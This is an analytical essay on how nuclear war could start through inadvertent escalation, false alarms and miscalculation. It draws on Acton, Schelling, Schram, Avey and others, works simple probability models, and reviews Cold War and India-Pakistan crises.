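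Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, gives reasons for thinking that this danger is growing:

- Conventional, cyber and anti-satellite weapons are getting better at reaching command systems.
- The United States, and probably Russia and China, rely increasingly on command equipment that serves both purposes.
- Cost-cutting after the Cold War left the American nuclear command system with fewer spares.
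- All three countries are developing conventional war plans that include attacks on an opponent's command systems.

New weapons can also turn satellites into targets. Long-range hypersonic gliders manoeuvre through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Ballistic-missile warning radars can hardly detect them, but warning satellites can detect their launch. If the United States deployed conventionally armed gliders, it would have a reason to attack Russian warning satellites, which previously had no role in conventional war.

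Acton thinks that confusing conventional and nuclear missiles could be more dangerous before launch than after it. After launch, a government might mistake an incoming conventional missile for a nuclear one and fire back, but the United States has enough secure weapons to wait until the missile lands and see what it was carrying. Before launch, the two can be hard to tell apart because some missiles, reportedly including China's DF-26, can carry either warhead. If American analysts mistook conventional missiles for nuclear ones, they might conclude that China was preparing to use nuclear weapons. If they made the opposite mistake, American aircraft might bomb nuclear missiles, and China could take that for the start of a campaign against its whole nuclear force. Hostile software in a nuclear command system could also be misread, because technicians may need a long time to tell whether it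 is meant for spying or sabotage.

Separating nuclear and conventional systems would help, but states may not want to. Russia and China may have come to see the mixture as useful because it gives the United States a reason to hesitate before attacking even their conventional forces. Military organisation also contributes to the problem. In the United States, regional commands plan conventional wars and Strategic Command plans nuclear ones, so the officers choosing targets for a bombing campaign may give little thought to its effect on the enemy's nuclear forces. Acton proposes that teams of civilian specialists check war plans for such effects. This is a modest remedy, but a government can adopt it without its rival's agreement.

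### Would a government fire its weapons for fear of losing them?

Many accounts of these dangers end with a government launching its nuclear weapons because it expects to lose them otherwise. Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, call this a false dilemma, because leaders rarely, if ever, have only two choices, launching their weapons or losing them. They criticize theorists for writing about pressures and spirals without explaining why a leader would think it sensible to launch.

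The formula for striking first partly supports them. A state with a few dozen missiles could not destroy enough American or Russian weapons to bring *A* well below *B*. Striking first would provoke a nuclear reply and might leave the state far worse off than losing its missiles to conventional bombs.

A government losing a conventional war might also fire one or two nuclear weapons to frighten its enemy into stopping, rather than to disarm it. Acton thinks first use would most probably be limited in this way. Battlefield nuclear weapons make this danger acute. Some have ranges of only about sixty kilometres, so armies must keep them near the front, where the enemy can bomb or overrun them. A state that lost them could still destroy cities with its longer-range missiles, but it would have lost its plan for ending the war on bearable terms.

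The stronger side may also feel pressure to escalate. According to Avey, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that a small arsenal protects its owner in peacetime but endangers it in war, because once fighting starts the enemy has a motive to remove the nuclear threat and, since the arsenal is vulnerable, a chance of doing so.

Kroenig and Massa also examined the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan, and found no case in which systems with both nuclear and conventional roles led to nuclear escalation. But these cases are a mild test, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991 and the superpowers never fought a large war against each other. Acton similarly discounts the many times the United States has fired cruise missiles of a type that can carry nuclear warheads at targets near Russia, because the two countries were not at war. He concedes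 that there is almost no evidence on either side. Kroenig and Massa seem right that entanglement is unlikely to lead straight to an all-out nuclear attack, but their argument is weaker for milder steps, such as threats and alerts, which could still make a war harder to stop.

### Delegated launch authority and false warning

Giving field commanders authority to launch is one of those steps. It protects a government against losing its weapons, or contact with them, before it can give an order. But as Avey notes, anything that makes weapons easier to use also weakens the assurance that nobody will use them without a decision by senior leaders. An officer watching tanks approach may not know that diplomats are about to agree on a ceasefire. If that officer fired within the rules, the launch would be hard to classify, because the officer chose to fire under rules the government had set, but no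 national leader decided to start a nuclear war at that moment.

Governments can also protect missiles by moving them. Missiles on trucks are hard to destroy once they leave their garrisons, but their departure looks much the same whether the owner fears an attack or is planning one. Russia's mobilisation in 1914 was ambiguous in the same way. A state can avoid sending this signal by keeping some weapons dispersed all the time, as several do with submarines. Storing warheads apart from missiles makes accidents less likely in peacetime, but in a crisis the state has to join them, which alarms its opponent when the missiles are most exposed. Acton thinks a state that intends to launch on warning would do better to keep a few missiles permanently ready, because this would slightly raise the risk of an accidental launch but greatly lower the risk of inadvertent escalation.

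False alarms are also more dangerous in wartime. Suppose that a warning system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on one night in a thousand. In peacetime, a government might put the chance of an attack on a given night at one in a million. If the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is still only about 0.1%. During a conventional war that is going badly, the government might put the nightly chance at one in a hundred, and the same alarm would raise it to about 91%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a warning system can produce harmless false alarms for decades and still be dangerous in a war.

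How long the government has to check whether a warning of attack is real depends on its plans. If it plans to absorb an attack before retaliating, it can wait to see whether anything explodes. It has only minutes if it plans to launch while enemy missiles are still in the air. If conventional strikes have already damaged its radars, it also has less information to rule out a mistake.

### How a shared risk becomes a threat

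Governments mostly want to reduce these dangers, but Thomas Schelling saw that they could also use them. A state cannot believably threaten to start a nuclear war over a minor prize, because it would be destroying itself, but it can threaten to do something that might get out of hand. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. If someone in a small boat threatens to drown everyone aboard, the others won't believe it, but if that person starts rocking the boat, they have a reason to give way before it tips over.

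Thomas Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a main consequence of limited war, and perhaps a purpose of it, is "to raise the risk of larger war". On this view, even a small conventional force that would lose the battle can deter an enemy, because fighting it could start a larger war. But if leaders could stop the escalation whenever they liked, nobody would have reason to fear it.

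A small calculation shows how the bargaining works. Two states are in a confrontation that goes in rounds, and one of them is deciding whether to hold out for another round or yield. Let *q* be the chance that the opponent yields in this round, *V* the value of winning, *r* the chance of disaster if neither yields, and *D* the loss in a disaster. Count yielding as zero. Holding out brings *V* with probability *q*, and it brings the loss *D* with probability (1 − *q*) × *r*, so it is worth doing if

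*qV* > (1 − *q*)*rD*, or in other words *r* < *qV* / ((1 − *q*)*D*).

If the opponent is as likely to yield as not, and disaster would be a hundred times worse than winning would be good, then *q* = 0.5, *V* = 1 and *D* = 100, and a state should hold out as long as *r* is under 1%. If the opponent wants the prize three times as much, its *V* is 3, and with the same *q* and *D* it can accept a risk of up to 3%. At 2% a round, the opponent should hold out and the first state should give way. A state that thinks it cares more therefore has a reason to raise the risk until only it is willing to go on.

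The risks add up. If each round carries a 1% risk of disaster and neither side yields for ten rounds, the total risk is 9.6% and the expected loss is more than nine times the value of the prize. No government would have accepted that at the start. But risks already survived don't count in the next decision, so the calculation is the same at each round as long as the government still thinks the opponent is as likely to yield as not. It should become less confident of that each time the opponent holds out. If *q*, the true chance that the opponent yields, were 0.1, the highest risk worth running would be about 0.11%, and the government would be running nine times that. The main danger in this example is miscalculating the opponent's resolve. A stray missile or a nervous officer might cause the accident, but it could happen only because both governments had kept the confrontation going.

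### Does the risk of nuclear war replace armies?

If the danger of escalation deters attack, a state might hope to spend less on conventional forces. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025, *International Organization*) tests this idea with a mathematical model. A defender decides how strong an army to build, and a challenger decides whether to try seizing something the defender holds. If it tries, the defender fights or gives way. Neither side values the prize enough to start a nuclear war on purpose, but while they fight there is a constant chance that the war will turn nuclear through error, delegated authority or damage to command systems.

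Longer wars are therefore riskier, and in the model, wars between equally matched sides last longest. When the nuclear risk is small, a war in which each side has an even chance of winning is nearly three times as likely to turn nuclear as one in which the defender has a 90% chance of winning.

Deterrence requires that the defender be willing to fight and that the challenger expect fighting to leave it worse off. Let *v* be the value of the prize, *c* the rate at which conventional war causes losses, *n* the rate at which a war turns nuclear and *N* the loss if it does. For simplicity, suppose that these values are the same for both sides and that Schram's measure of how quickly armies settle a war equals 1. Then the defender will fight only if its chance of winning is at least 1 − *v*/(*c* + *nN*), and the challenger will stay away only if the defender's chance of winning is at least *v*/(*c*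 + *nN*). The defender needs an army strong enough to meet the higher requirement.

The table uses invented figures: *c* is 1, *N* is 100, and *n* is either zero or 0.0025.

| Value of the prize | Chance of winning the defender needs, with no nuclear risk | Chance it needs with nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low (*v* = 0.4) | 60% | 68% |
| High (*v* = 0.8) | 80% | 64% |

When both sides value a territory highly, the defender's main problem is deterring the challenger. Nuclear risk makes war worse for the challenger, so the defender can deter it with a smaller army. When neither side values the territory much, the challenger may doubt that the defender will fight at all. Nuclear risk makes war worse for the defender too, so the defender needs a larger army to be willing to face that risk. Schram thinks both sides valued West Germany highly and placed little value on many places outside Europe.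 This would help explain why President Eisenhower's administration found it hard to replace conventional forces with nuclear threats.

In the model, greater nuclear risk also leads to fewer wars, though partly because defenders sometimes surrender the prize rather than fight. When wars do happen, each side has reason to finish quickly, which may require more force. Schram's example is the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when some 30,000 troops encircled Budapest and crushed the uprising in about eight days, before the West could be drawn in. The case fits the model but is weak evidence for it, since the Soviet Union had many other reasons to want a quick victory.

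The result assumes that a short war is safe. Posen's work gives a reason to doubt this, because a fast, overwhelming attack is likely to hit radars, headquarters and communications in its first hours. Schram leaves it to later research whether rapid decisions or a heavy first strike raise the nuclear risk. He also excludes crises in which the danger arises without fighting, as it did over Cuba in 1962.

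### Four kinds of nuclear crisis

Schelling's argument conflicts with the stability-instability paradox, which holds that if neither side can win a nuclear war and both know it, each may feel free to fight the other with conventional weapons, confident that the war won't turn nuclear. Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, usually gets the credit for stating it in 1965. Eisenhower had heard a version by 1958, when he sceptically told his National Security Council that someone had called mutual deterrence an umbrella for small wars. Deng Xiaoping, later China's leader, warned that conventional war remained possible because perhaps nobody would dare to use nuclear weapons.

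The paradox works only if leaders can keep a conventional war conventional. Robert Jervis argued that they could not rely on this, because escalation can happen even if no one wants it. The political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald argued in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) that each view fits some crises. They sort crises by how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and by how far leaders can control escalation.

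| | Leaders can largely control escalation | Leaders cannot reliably control escalation |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong incentives to use nuclear weapons first** | Staircase | Firestorm |
| **Weak incentives to use nuclear weapons first** | Stability-instability | Brinkmanship |

In a staircase crisis, the danger is that leaders decide to use nuclear weapons after climbing towards it by deliberate steps, much as in the 44-rung "escalation ladder" that the American strategist Herman Kahn drew up in the 1960s. In a stability-instability crisis, nuclear weapons stay in the background and conventional fighting is tempting because it seems safe. In a brinkmanship crisis, the kind Schelling described, nobody has much reason to fire first, but events may slip out of control. In a firestorm, leaders have reasons to fire first and little control over events, so a small incident could quickly lead to nuclear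 use.

In the formulas already given, a low ratio of *A* to *B* corresponds roughly to a strong incentive to fire first, and a high *r* to poor control.

Leaders may not know which kind of crisis they are in, though, and the two sides may disagree. A government that thinks it is in a stability-instability crisis will take risks it would avoid in a firestorm. Fighting can also change the kind of crisis. Strikes like those Posen describes would increase the other side's incentive to fire and reduce both sides' control, turning the mildest kind of crisis into the worst without either government intending it.

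### Does fear of losing control keep leaders careful?

Avey argues that these dangers themselves help keep the peace, because leaders avoid a war that they know might get out of their control. He uses "inadvertent escalation" broadly enough to include accidents. If governments had perfect control of their nuclear forces, he argues, limited war would look safe and they would fight more often.

Brendan Green, whose book Avey reviews, sees a contradiction in this argument, which supposes that leaders lack control of their own armed forces yet have enough control to stop in time. If states are so prone to irrational escalation, it is unclear why peacetime deterrence should be any safer. Leaders might also ignore the danger, persuading themselves that they can manage a war.

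Avey argues that the danger of unintended escalation and leaders' fear of it both vary. In peacetime, leaders know little about alert procedures and have other things to think about. As war approaches, armed forces start unfamiliar operations, the danger rises and leaders begin to notice it. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American military test-fired an intercontinental missile because the test was already scheduled, and an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet territory. President Kennedy complained that there was always someone who "doesn't get the word". Avey argues that surprises like these make leaders more reluctant to fight.

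Even if neither side can win a nuclear war, leaders may make their weapons readier to fire, and so create the danger that is supposed to restrain them. Avey finds several reasons for this in the books he reviews, none of which requires a plan to strike first. Leaders may doubt that their forces would survive, suspect that the enemy thinks differently about deterrence, want nuclear options against a conventional attack, or feel that they must demonstrate resolve.

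Avey's main test case is the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan. Bell and Macdonald judged the danger of inadvertent escalation there to be low, because of where the fighting took place, how India controlled its nuclear weapons, and the clear red lines and means of communication between the two sides. By Avey's reasoning, that low danger makes the outbreak of war unsurprising. India decided early not to press too hard, partly, Avey thinks, because it feared what Pakistan's delegated command arrangements might lead to if the war spread. He also thinks that less fear of inadvertent escalation explains why states without nuclear weapons have sometimes attacked states that have them. With only one arsenal involved, neither side has to rush to protect its nuclear weapons from the other's.

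This is a plausible account of why crises have so far stopped short, but it rests on few cases. Avey calls the discussion provisional, and other explanations also fit Kargil, including Pakistan's diplomatic isolation and India's success on the battlefield. The Cuban example is also mixed evidence, because Kennedy learned about the U-2 after it had strayed and was lucky that nothing worse happened.

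Even if Avey is right, fewer wars do not necessarily mean less nuclear danger. Suppose that two rivals with safe, well-controlled weapons would fight once in fifty years, with a 2% chance that the war turned nuclear. With dangerous weapons they might fight only once in a hundred years, but with a 10% chance. The yearly risk of nuclear war would be 0.04% in the first case and 0.1% in the second. Other figures could reverse the result, and nobody has good estimates.

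The argument also applies only to dangers that leaders know about. A president who does not know that a planned air strike would cut off an enemy's nuclear command cannot be deterred by that fact. Fixing such a hazard, by changing the target list or giving nuclear forces their own communications, would make war less dangerous without making leaders bolder.

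## How often have accidents and mistakes led to war?

No agreed list of accidental wars exists, so scholars have counted related things. Some count the wars that a state began because it thought an enemy was about to attack, and others count the wars that went badly for the state that began them. None of these wars were accidents, because somebody chose to fight them. But the first kind is still relevant, because a false alarm would most probably cause a war by convincing a government that an attack was coming. If governments hardly ever attack for that reason, accidents are less likely to lead to war.

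### Wars begun out of fear

In a 1995 article, the American political scientist Dan Reiter examined the interstate wars since 1816 and counted three as pre-emptive. The Carnegie Council, an institute that studies ethics in international affairs, lists them as the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six Day War of 1967. Reiter, as quoted by E-International Relations, says that pre-emption is "motivated by fear, not by greed", so a state that strikes first to seize territory does not count, however much it gains from surprise.

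All three cases are open to dispute. Kurtulus (2007), in *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"*, disputes that the 1967 war was pre-emptive, and the historian Roland Popp thinks Israel's leaders saw Egypt's blockade of the Straits of Tiran as an opportunity. The American historian Hal Brands adds that Egypt's leaders could hardly have been unaware of the danger when they moved troops into Sinai and closed Israel's Red Sea port. The Korean case depends on whether China expected an invasion soon or simply would not tolerate an American army on its border. Germany's motives in 1914 look more preventive than pre-emptive. Removing any of the three would make pre-emptive war even rarer, which strengthens Reiter's argument.

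Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, reaches a much higher figure by counting a broader category, pre-emptive and preventive wars. He took the 79 interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 that killed at least a thousand people in battle, and used databases that record which states wanted to overturn the existing order. He classed a war as pre-emptive or preventive if a state content with that order attacked one that was not. His best estimate is that 29% of the wars qualify, with a range of 19% to 33% depending on the coding. The share rose from 15–18% before 1900 to 30–39% after 1945.

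Three wars would be about 4% of Lindley's 79. His databases do not record how soon the feared attack was expected, so he cannot separate preemptive wars from preventive ones, but if Reiter's count is roughly right, nearly all of Lindley's cases must be preventive. His rule is also questionable, because a contented state can attack for reasons other than fear. The rule has some support, though, because the attackers he identifies had less than half the power of the states they attacked, while states that wanted to change the existing order usually had at least twice the power of their victims. Fear that an enemy would be stronger in years to come seems to have started many more wars than fear of an attack within days.

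Reiter's cases may not tell us much about nuclear-armed states. Only two date from after 1945, and neither was fought between two states with established nuclear arsenals. No government in any of the cases had to decide within minutes whether a missile warning was real.

### Wars that went wrong for the side that began them

Lindley and Schildkraut, in *Is War Rational?*, used the same databases to measure miscalculation. They assume that states start wars intending to win, so a government that starts a war and fails to win it must have misjudged something. The side that started the war won 55% of the 79 wars, but initiators did worse over time.

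| Period | Wars | Initiator won | Initiator lost | Draw or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1900 | 32 | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| 1901–1991 | 47 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| of which 1946–1991 | 23 | 33% | 39% | 28% |

They conclude that miscalculation and misperception have come to dominate decisions to go to war, and that deterrence is getting harder as a result because it depends on opponents who calculate well.

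The databases often disagree about who started a war, and one lists Poland as the initiator of the Second World War because it took the first militarised action. But Lindley and Schildkraut tried four other combinations of initiator and outcome, and the initiators' win rate fell after 1900 in every one. The exact figure for the period since 1945 is less certain because it rests on seven or eight victories in 23 wars, so recoding a single war would move it by about four percentage points.

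Losing a war is much weaker evidence that a government miscalculated. For example, a government might expect to end up 30 points worse off if it waits, because its rival is growing stronger. If it attacks now, victory would leave it 20 points better off and defeat 40 points worse off. With a one-in-three chance of winning, its expected loss from attacking is 20 points, which is less than the loss from waiting. Governments in this position would lose two wars in three without ever misjudging the odds. These figures are invented, but Lindley's later finding that many attackers were much weaker than their targets suggests real governments have faced something like this choice.

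Lindley and Schildkraut consider a related objection. Many writers think Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, attacked Israel in 1973 knowing that he could not win on the battlefield, and hoped the war would bring international pressure on Israel to return territory. Lindley and Schildkraut reply that Sadat would still have preferred to win. No doubt he would, but he miscalculated only if he mistakenly expected to win. They have a better answer to the objection that some attackers were simply unlucky. They argue that luck should not have turned against attackers in particular over a century.

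Theory also suggests why sensible governments sometimes lose wars they started. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses. One reason is that each government has private knowledge of its own strength and determination, which it may hide or exaggerate. Another is that a government may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep a bargain both sides would prefer to war. Lindley and Schildkraut count even the best possible calculation from incomplete information as a miscalculation if the result was not the intended one. That definition is defensible, but it means their figure measures how often wars surprise governments, not how often governments reason badly. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Erik Gartzke concludes that forecasters may get good at anticipating crises and still do little better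 than chance at predicting which of them will become wars.

The evidence on miscalculation is more about how far wars spread than how they begin. *The Past and Future of War*, a study of great-power wars since 1648, concludes that states rarely deliberately start systemic wars (those that draw in the leading powers), and that these wars come from misjudging the resolve or strength of others. Most historians now think the same about 1914, though there have been few such wars to generalise from.

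### Why most incidents stop short of war

Counting wars leaves out the accidents and mistakes that no war followed. The Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* warns that analysts who study the times states fight and ignore the times they settle peacefully will misjudge their rivals.

In the CNAS article, Erik Lin-Greenberg explains why incidents can end peacefully. Leaders choose how to respond, and they often look for a response that reduces tensions. In January 2024 a drone attack by an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers, and in April Iran fired a large number of drones and missiles at Israel. Neither led to full-scale war at the time. Israel and Iran did fight in June 2025, but that war began with a planned Israeli attack. For incidents to end peacefully, Lin-Greenberg argues, leaders need some way to communicate, directly or through others, and each side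 must be able to claim that it has not lost.

Reiter (2025) goes further in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, the opening chapter of a book on Cold War crises. He disputes Schelling's idea that states gain bargaining power by giving up control. He holds that states almost never do this, because losing control could drag them into a war they do not want. They sign alliance treaties with loopholes and keep computers out of the decision to go to war. They may move forces close to an opponent, but not in a way that creates a real risk of unintended war. On this account, the Berlin and Cuban crises were much less dangerous than most people believe. He also argues that aerial reconnaissance and electronic communications have made inadvertent escalation much less likely since 1945, so earlier cases are a poor guide to it. Those cases would include 1914, one of the three wars in his own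 earlier count.

In *Untied Hands*, a short article about the same book, Reiter (2025) extends the argument to recent events, where he seems too confident. He describes the India-Pakistan fighting of May 2025 as "some border clashes" that fizzled out, though it included the strike on Nur Khan. His general claim that states can secure peace when all of them want it is also hard to test, because one can always say afterwards that a state that ended up at war did not want peace enough.

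### Incidents from Cuba to Poland

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet troops in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot. American officials had expected to answer such an attack by bombing the missile site responsible. Kennedy held off, and the crisis ended the next day. The episode is good evidence for Lin-Greenberg's argument, since Kennedy knew what had happened, had time to think and chose restraint.

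On the same day, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) gives two versions of what followed. In one, the commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and another officer on board, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to permit the launch. In the other, Arkhipov helped to calm Savitsky down, but the submarine was never close to firing. If the first version is true, Kennedy's restraint had nothing to do with the outcome, because he did not know that a launch was being considered.

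The events of 1983 are even harder to assess. On 1 September Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace. On 26 September a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a handful of missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real first strike would involve many more missiles and reported a false alarm. In November NATO rehearsed the move to nuclear war in a command exercise called Able Archer 83. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, later said that the exercise had brought the world closer to nuclear war than at any time since 1962.

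The journalist Michael Dobbs retells all this in *The Six Minute War* (2026). In *Unfriendly Exchange* (2026), a review of the book, Jeffrey Lewis recommends it as a narrative but notes that Dobbs spends little time on scholars who doubt that Soviet leaders really feared an attack. Lewis suspects that there was a war scare, but only on the Soviet side. The Americans took Soviet complaints for propaganda and began to worry only later, as intelligence analysts pieced together signs of unusual military activity. Telling the events in chronological order therefore makes them seem clearer than they were to anyone at the time.

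Baum and his colleagues call this situation "one-sided tensions", in which one state feels threatened and the other does not notice. It poses a problem for the argument from restraint, because leaders can step back only from a danger they see. Kennedy saw the danger he faced, but if the Soviet Union put some of its nuclear forces on alert in 1983, President Reagan did not know about it. The doubters may be right that Soviet fear was slight, in which case the 1983 episode shows very little.

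On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for eleven days, until the United States sent a letter of regret. The National Interest's *U.S.-China Tensions Are Unlikely to Lead to War* argues that officials had good reason to defuse the crisis because neither country was preparing for a major war or had a public eager for one. Those conditions may not last, and the same article acknowledges that the potential for a dangerous military crisis between the two countries may be growing.

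Pakistan had to decide whether India's stray missile of March 2022 was the start of an attack before India had explained it, so one of Lin-Greenberg's conditions for restraint was missing. Pakistan had to go by what it could see, which was one missile and no sign of others. Petrov's reasoning was similar.

On 15 November 2022, during a heavy Russian attack on Ukraine, a missile hit the Polish village of Przewodów, near the Ukrainian border, and killed two people. Early news reports blamed Russia, which would have meant that Russia had struck a NATO member. President Biden soon said that the missile's path made a launch from Russia unlikely, and the next day Polish and NATO leaders said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. Ukraine's president disputed this. NATO governments took time to examine the evidence. They could do so because one explosion in a village did not threaten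 their ability to retaliate.

In each of these cases, the incident was small and somebody waited. None of them resembles the wartime situations that worry Posen and Acton.

### What a clean record can prove

India and Pakistan have been through about eight serious crises without using nuclear weapons. That sounds reassuring, but it is possible to work out how much it should reassure anyone. Suppose that every crisis carries the same probability *p* of nuclear use, and that the outcome of one crisis has no influence on the next. The chance of eight crises without nuclear use is then (1 − *p*)^8. This falls to 5% when

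*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31.

If the true risk were 31% per crisis, the two countries would still have had one chance in twenty of coming through all eight. By the usual statistical convention, the record rules out only risks above 31%. This limit falls slowly as the number of crises grows.

| Crises without nuclear use | Highest risk per crisis not excluded at the 95% level |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
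| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |

It would take about 300 crises to exclude a risk of more than 1%.

The 31% is an upper bound, not an estimate. A risk of 5% per crisis would have produced the same clean record about two times in three, and a risk of one in a million would have produced it almost every time. Telling these risks apart requires other evidence, such as what leaders said to one another or how they controlled their weapons.

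The assumptions that the crises were independent and equally risky are also doubtful. Governments learn from each crisis, and may become either more cautious or overconfident. Some of the crises also came before India and Pakistan openly tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and others came after. If seven of the crises carried no risk and the eighth carried a 50% risk, there would still be a 50% chance of a clean record, and averaging the risk over all eight would hide the dangerous one.

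The same calculation for the whole world is hardly more reassuring. No state used nuclear weapons in war in the eighty years from 1946 to 2025. If the risk was the same each year, this record rules out an annual risk above about 3.7% with 95% confidence. At that rate, nuclear war would be more likely than not within nineteen years.

The historical record is also biased, because if a Cold War incident had ended in a full nuclear exchange, there might be nobody left to write about it. If a thousand planets each went through sixty incidents, with a 1% chance of destruction in each, about 547 would survive. Historians on those planets would find that no incident had ever destroyed their world, and they might conclude that incidents are harmless, although nearly half the planets were gone. This bias is smaller for a limited regional war, which many historians elsewhere would survive, so it affects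 the Soviet-American record more than the Indian and Pakistani one.

Survival so far is some evidence that the risk of nuclear war was low, even though people killed in such a war could not have drawn any conclusion. Similarly, someone forced to play Russian roulette with an unfamiliar revolver who survives twenty pulls of the trigger has good reason to suspect that the gun is empty. People who study such selection effects disagree about how strong this evidence is.

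### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Because the historical record leaves the probability of such a war so uncertain, some researchers have tried to estimate it by breaking it into parts. Baum and colleagues found only a handful of such studies in seven decades. Their model has fourteen routes to nuclear war, including false alarms, escalation from a conventional war and a terrorist bomb that a government mistakes for an attack by another state. They also collected sixty historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war. They chose not to estimate the probability because they thought it would take too much guesswork.

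A simple version of the method shows why. Suppose that a serious false alarm occurs twice a year, that 5% of these alarms fall during a crisis, that officials believe 2% of those, and that leaders launch in response to 10% of the alarms that officials believe. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of 0.02% a year. If each of the three percentages were three times as high, which nobody could rule out, the risk would be 0.54%, or 27 times as high. The percentages also depend on one another, since officials are more likely to believe an alarm in a severe crisis than in a mild one.

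Estimates by people with access to secret intelligence are not obviously better. Lewis recalls that in autumn 2022 some Biden administration officials reportedly put the odds that Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine at 50–50. Russia did not use them, but there was an even chance of that if the officials were right, so the outcome doesn't show whether they had detected a real danger or had panicked.

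### Do near misses show danger or resilience?

Experts disagree about how close the same incidents came to nuclear war. A 2014 study led by Patricia Lewis, then at the British think tank Chatham House, argues that many came quite close. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that none since the Second World War had. Baum and his colleagues say they left closeness out of their dataset because of this disagreement.

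How close an incident came to war depends largely on how many safeguards were left when it ended. Petrov, who is often credited with preventing a nuclear war, had no authority to launch anything. If he had passed the warning on as genuine, senior commanders and the Soviet leadership would still have had to believe it and order a launch, and ground radars would soon have been able to show whether any missiles were coming. Tertrais's side can fairly argue that several safeguards remained. In the more alarming account of the submarine incident, Arkhipov was the last one. Settling which account of that incident is true would do more to show how dangerous the Cold War was than adding another dozen false alarms to the list.

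The safeguards are not independent either. In calm times, if an officer doubts a warning, his commanders will probably doubt it too. During a war, they may all be expecting an attack and relying on the same faulty screen, so that four safeguards give little more protection than one.

Near misses can also make later accidents less likely. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 because messages had travelled so slowly during the Cuban crisis. Such fixes depend on officials treating the earlier incident as dangerous. If governments do fix what went wrong, the risk in 1962 is a poor guide to the risk now, and the fixes may not help with weapons or rivalries that did not exist then.

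Governments have to take some view of how often accidents lead to war when they decide how ready to keep their weapons. A government that sides with Tertrais will see little risk in keeping its missiles ready to fire, while one that sides with Patricia Lewis will want to give its officers more time.

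## How close have India and Pakistan come to nuclear war?

India and Pakistan have fought over Kashmir since British rule ended in 1947. Each holds part of it, and a ceasefire boundary called the Line of Control separates the two parts. Both countries tested nuclear weapons openly in 1998 but could probably have built them some years earlier. None of their eight crises since the mid-1980s led to nuclear use, but in at least four, American officials feared that it might. Indian and Pakistani officials have mostly denied that those fears had any basis.

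### Seven crises before 2025

In late 1986 India began Brasstacks, a very large military exercise in the desert near the Pakistani border. Pakistan could not tell whether it was a rehearsal or cover for an invasion, so it kept its armoured reserves in the field and moved some of them opposite Indian Punjab, where India was fighting Sikh separatists. India saw this as a threat to cut Punjab off, and in January 1987 it rushed troops to the border. Most historians think neither government wanted a war, though some suspect that India's army chief hoped to provoke one. In early February diplomats agreed on a withdrawal in stages. The Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan had told an Indian journalist in late January that Pakistan had the bomb, but the interview did not appear until March, too late to deter India during the crisis if he meant it as a warning.

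The 1990 crisis grew out of an uprising in Indian-administered Kashmir, where Pakistan was helping to arm the insurgents. Both armies reinforced the border, and each suspected the other of preparing to attack. American military attachés who travelled near the front found that neither side had brought its main tank formations forward. In May President George H.W. Bush sent Robert Gates, his deputy national security adviser, to both capitals, and the tension eased over the following weeks. Three years later the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that Pakistan had been readying nuclear weapons, and quoted a senior CIA official who found the episode more frightening than the Cuban missile crisis. The American ambassadors to India and Pakistan during the crisis disputed his account.

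In the winter of 1998–99 Pakistani soldiers, whom Pakistan passed off as Kashmiri militants, occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the Line of Control near Kargil. India did not discover them until May, having misjudged Pakistan's intentions after its own prime minister visited Lahore in February to improve relations. Pakistan's generals had expected India to accept the loss or respond weakly. Instead India retook most of the heights, losing more than 500 soldiers, but forbade its pilots to cross the line. On 4 July Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington, where President Clinton insisted that Pakistan withdraw. Bruce Riedel, an American official at the meeting, later wrote that US intelligence had seen signs of Pakistan preparing its nuclear missiles. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's army chief, wrote in his memoirs that the country's nuclear capability was not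 yet operational.

On 13 December 2001 gunmen attacked India's parliament. India blamed groups based in Pakistan and mobilised, and perhaps a million soldiers came to face one another along the border. Pakistan had underestimated how strongly India would react to an attack by militants it tolerated. India had expected to frighten Pakistan quickly, but its heavy formations took about three weeks to reach the border, and by then Pakistan had deployed its own army and American diplomats were trying to defuse the crisis. War seemed closest after 14 May 2002, when gunmen killed more than thirty people at an army camp in Kashmir, many of them members of soldiers' families. In June the US deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, brought New Delhi a promise from Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, to permanently stop militants crossing the Line of Control in Kashmir, and that autumn India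 began sending its troops home. Indian officers concluded that they needed to be able to launch smaller attacks within days, and Pakistan later developed a short-range nuclear missile to deter such attacks.

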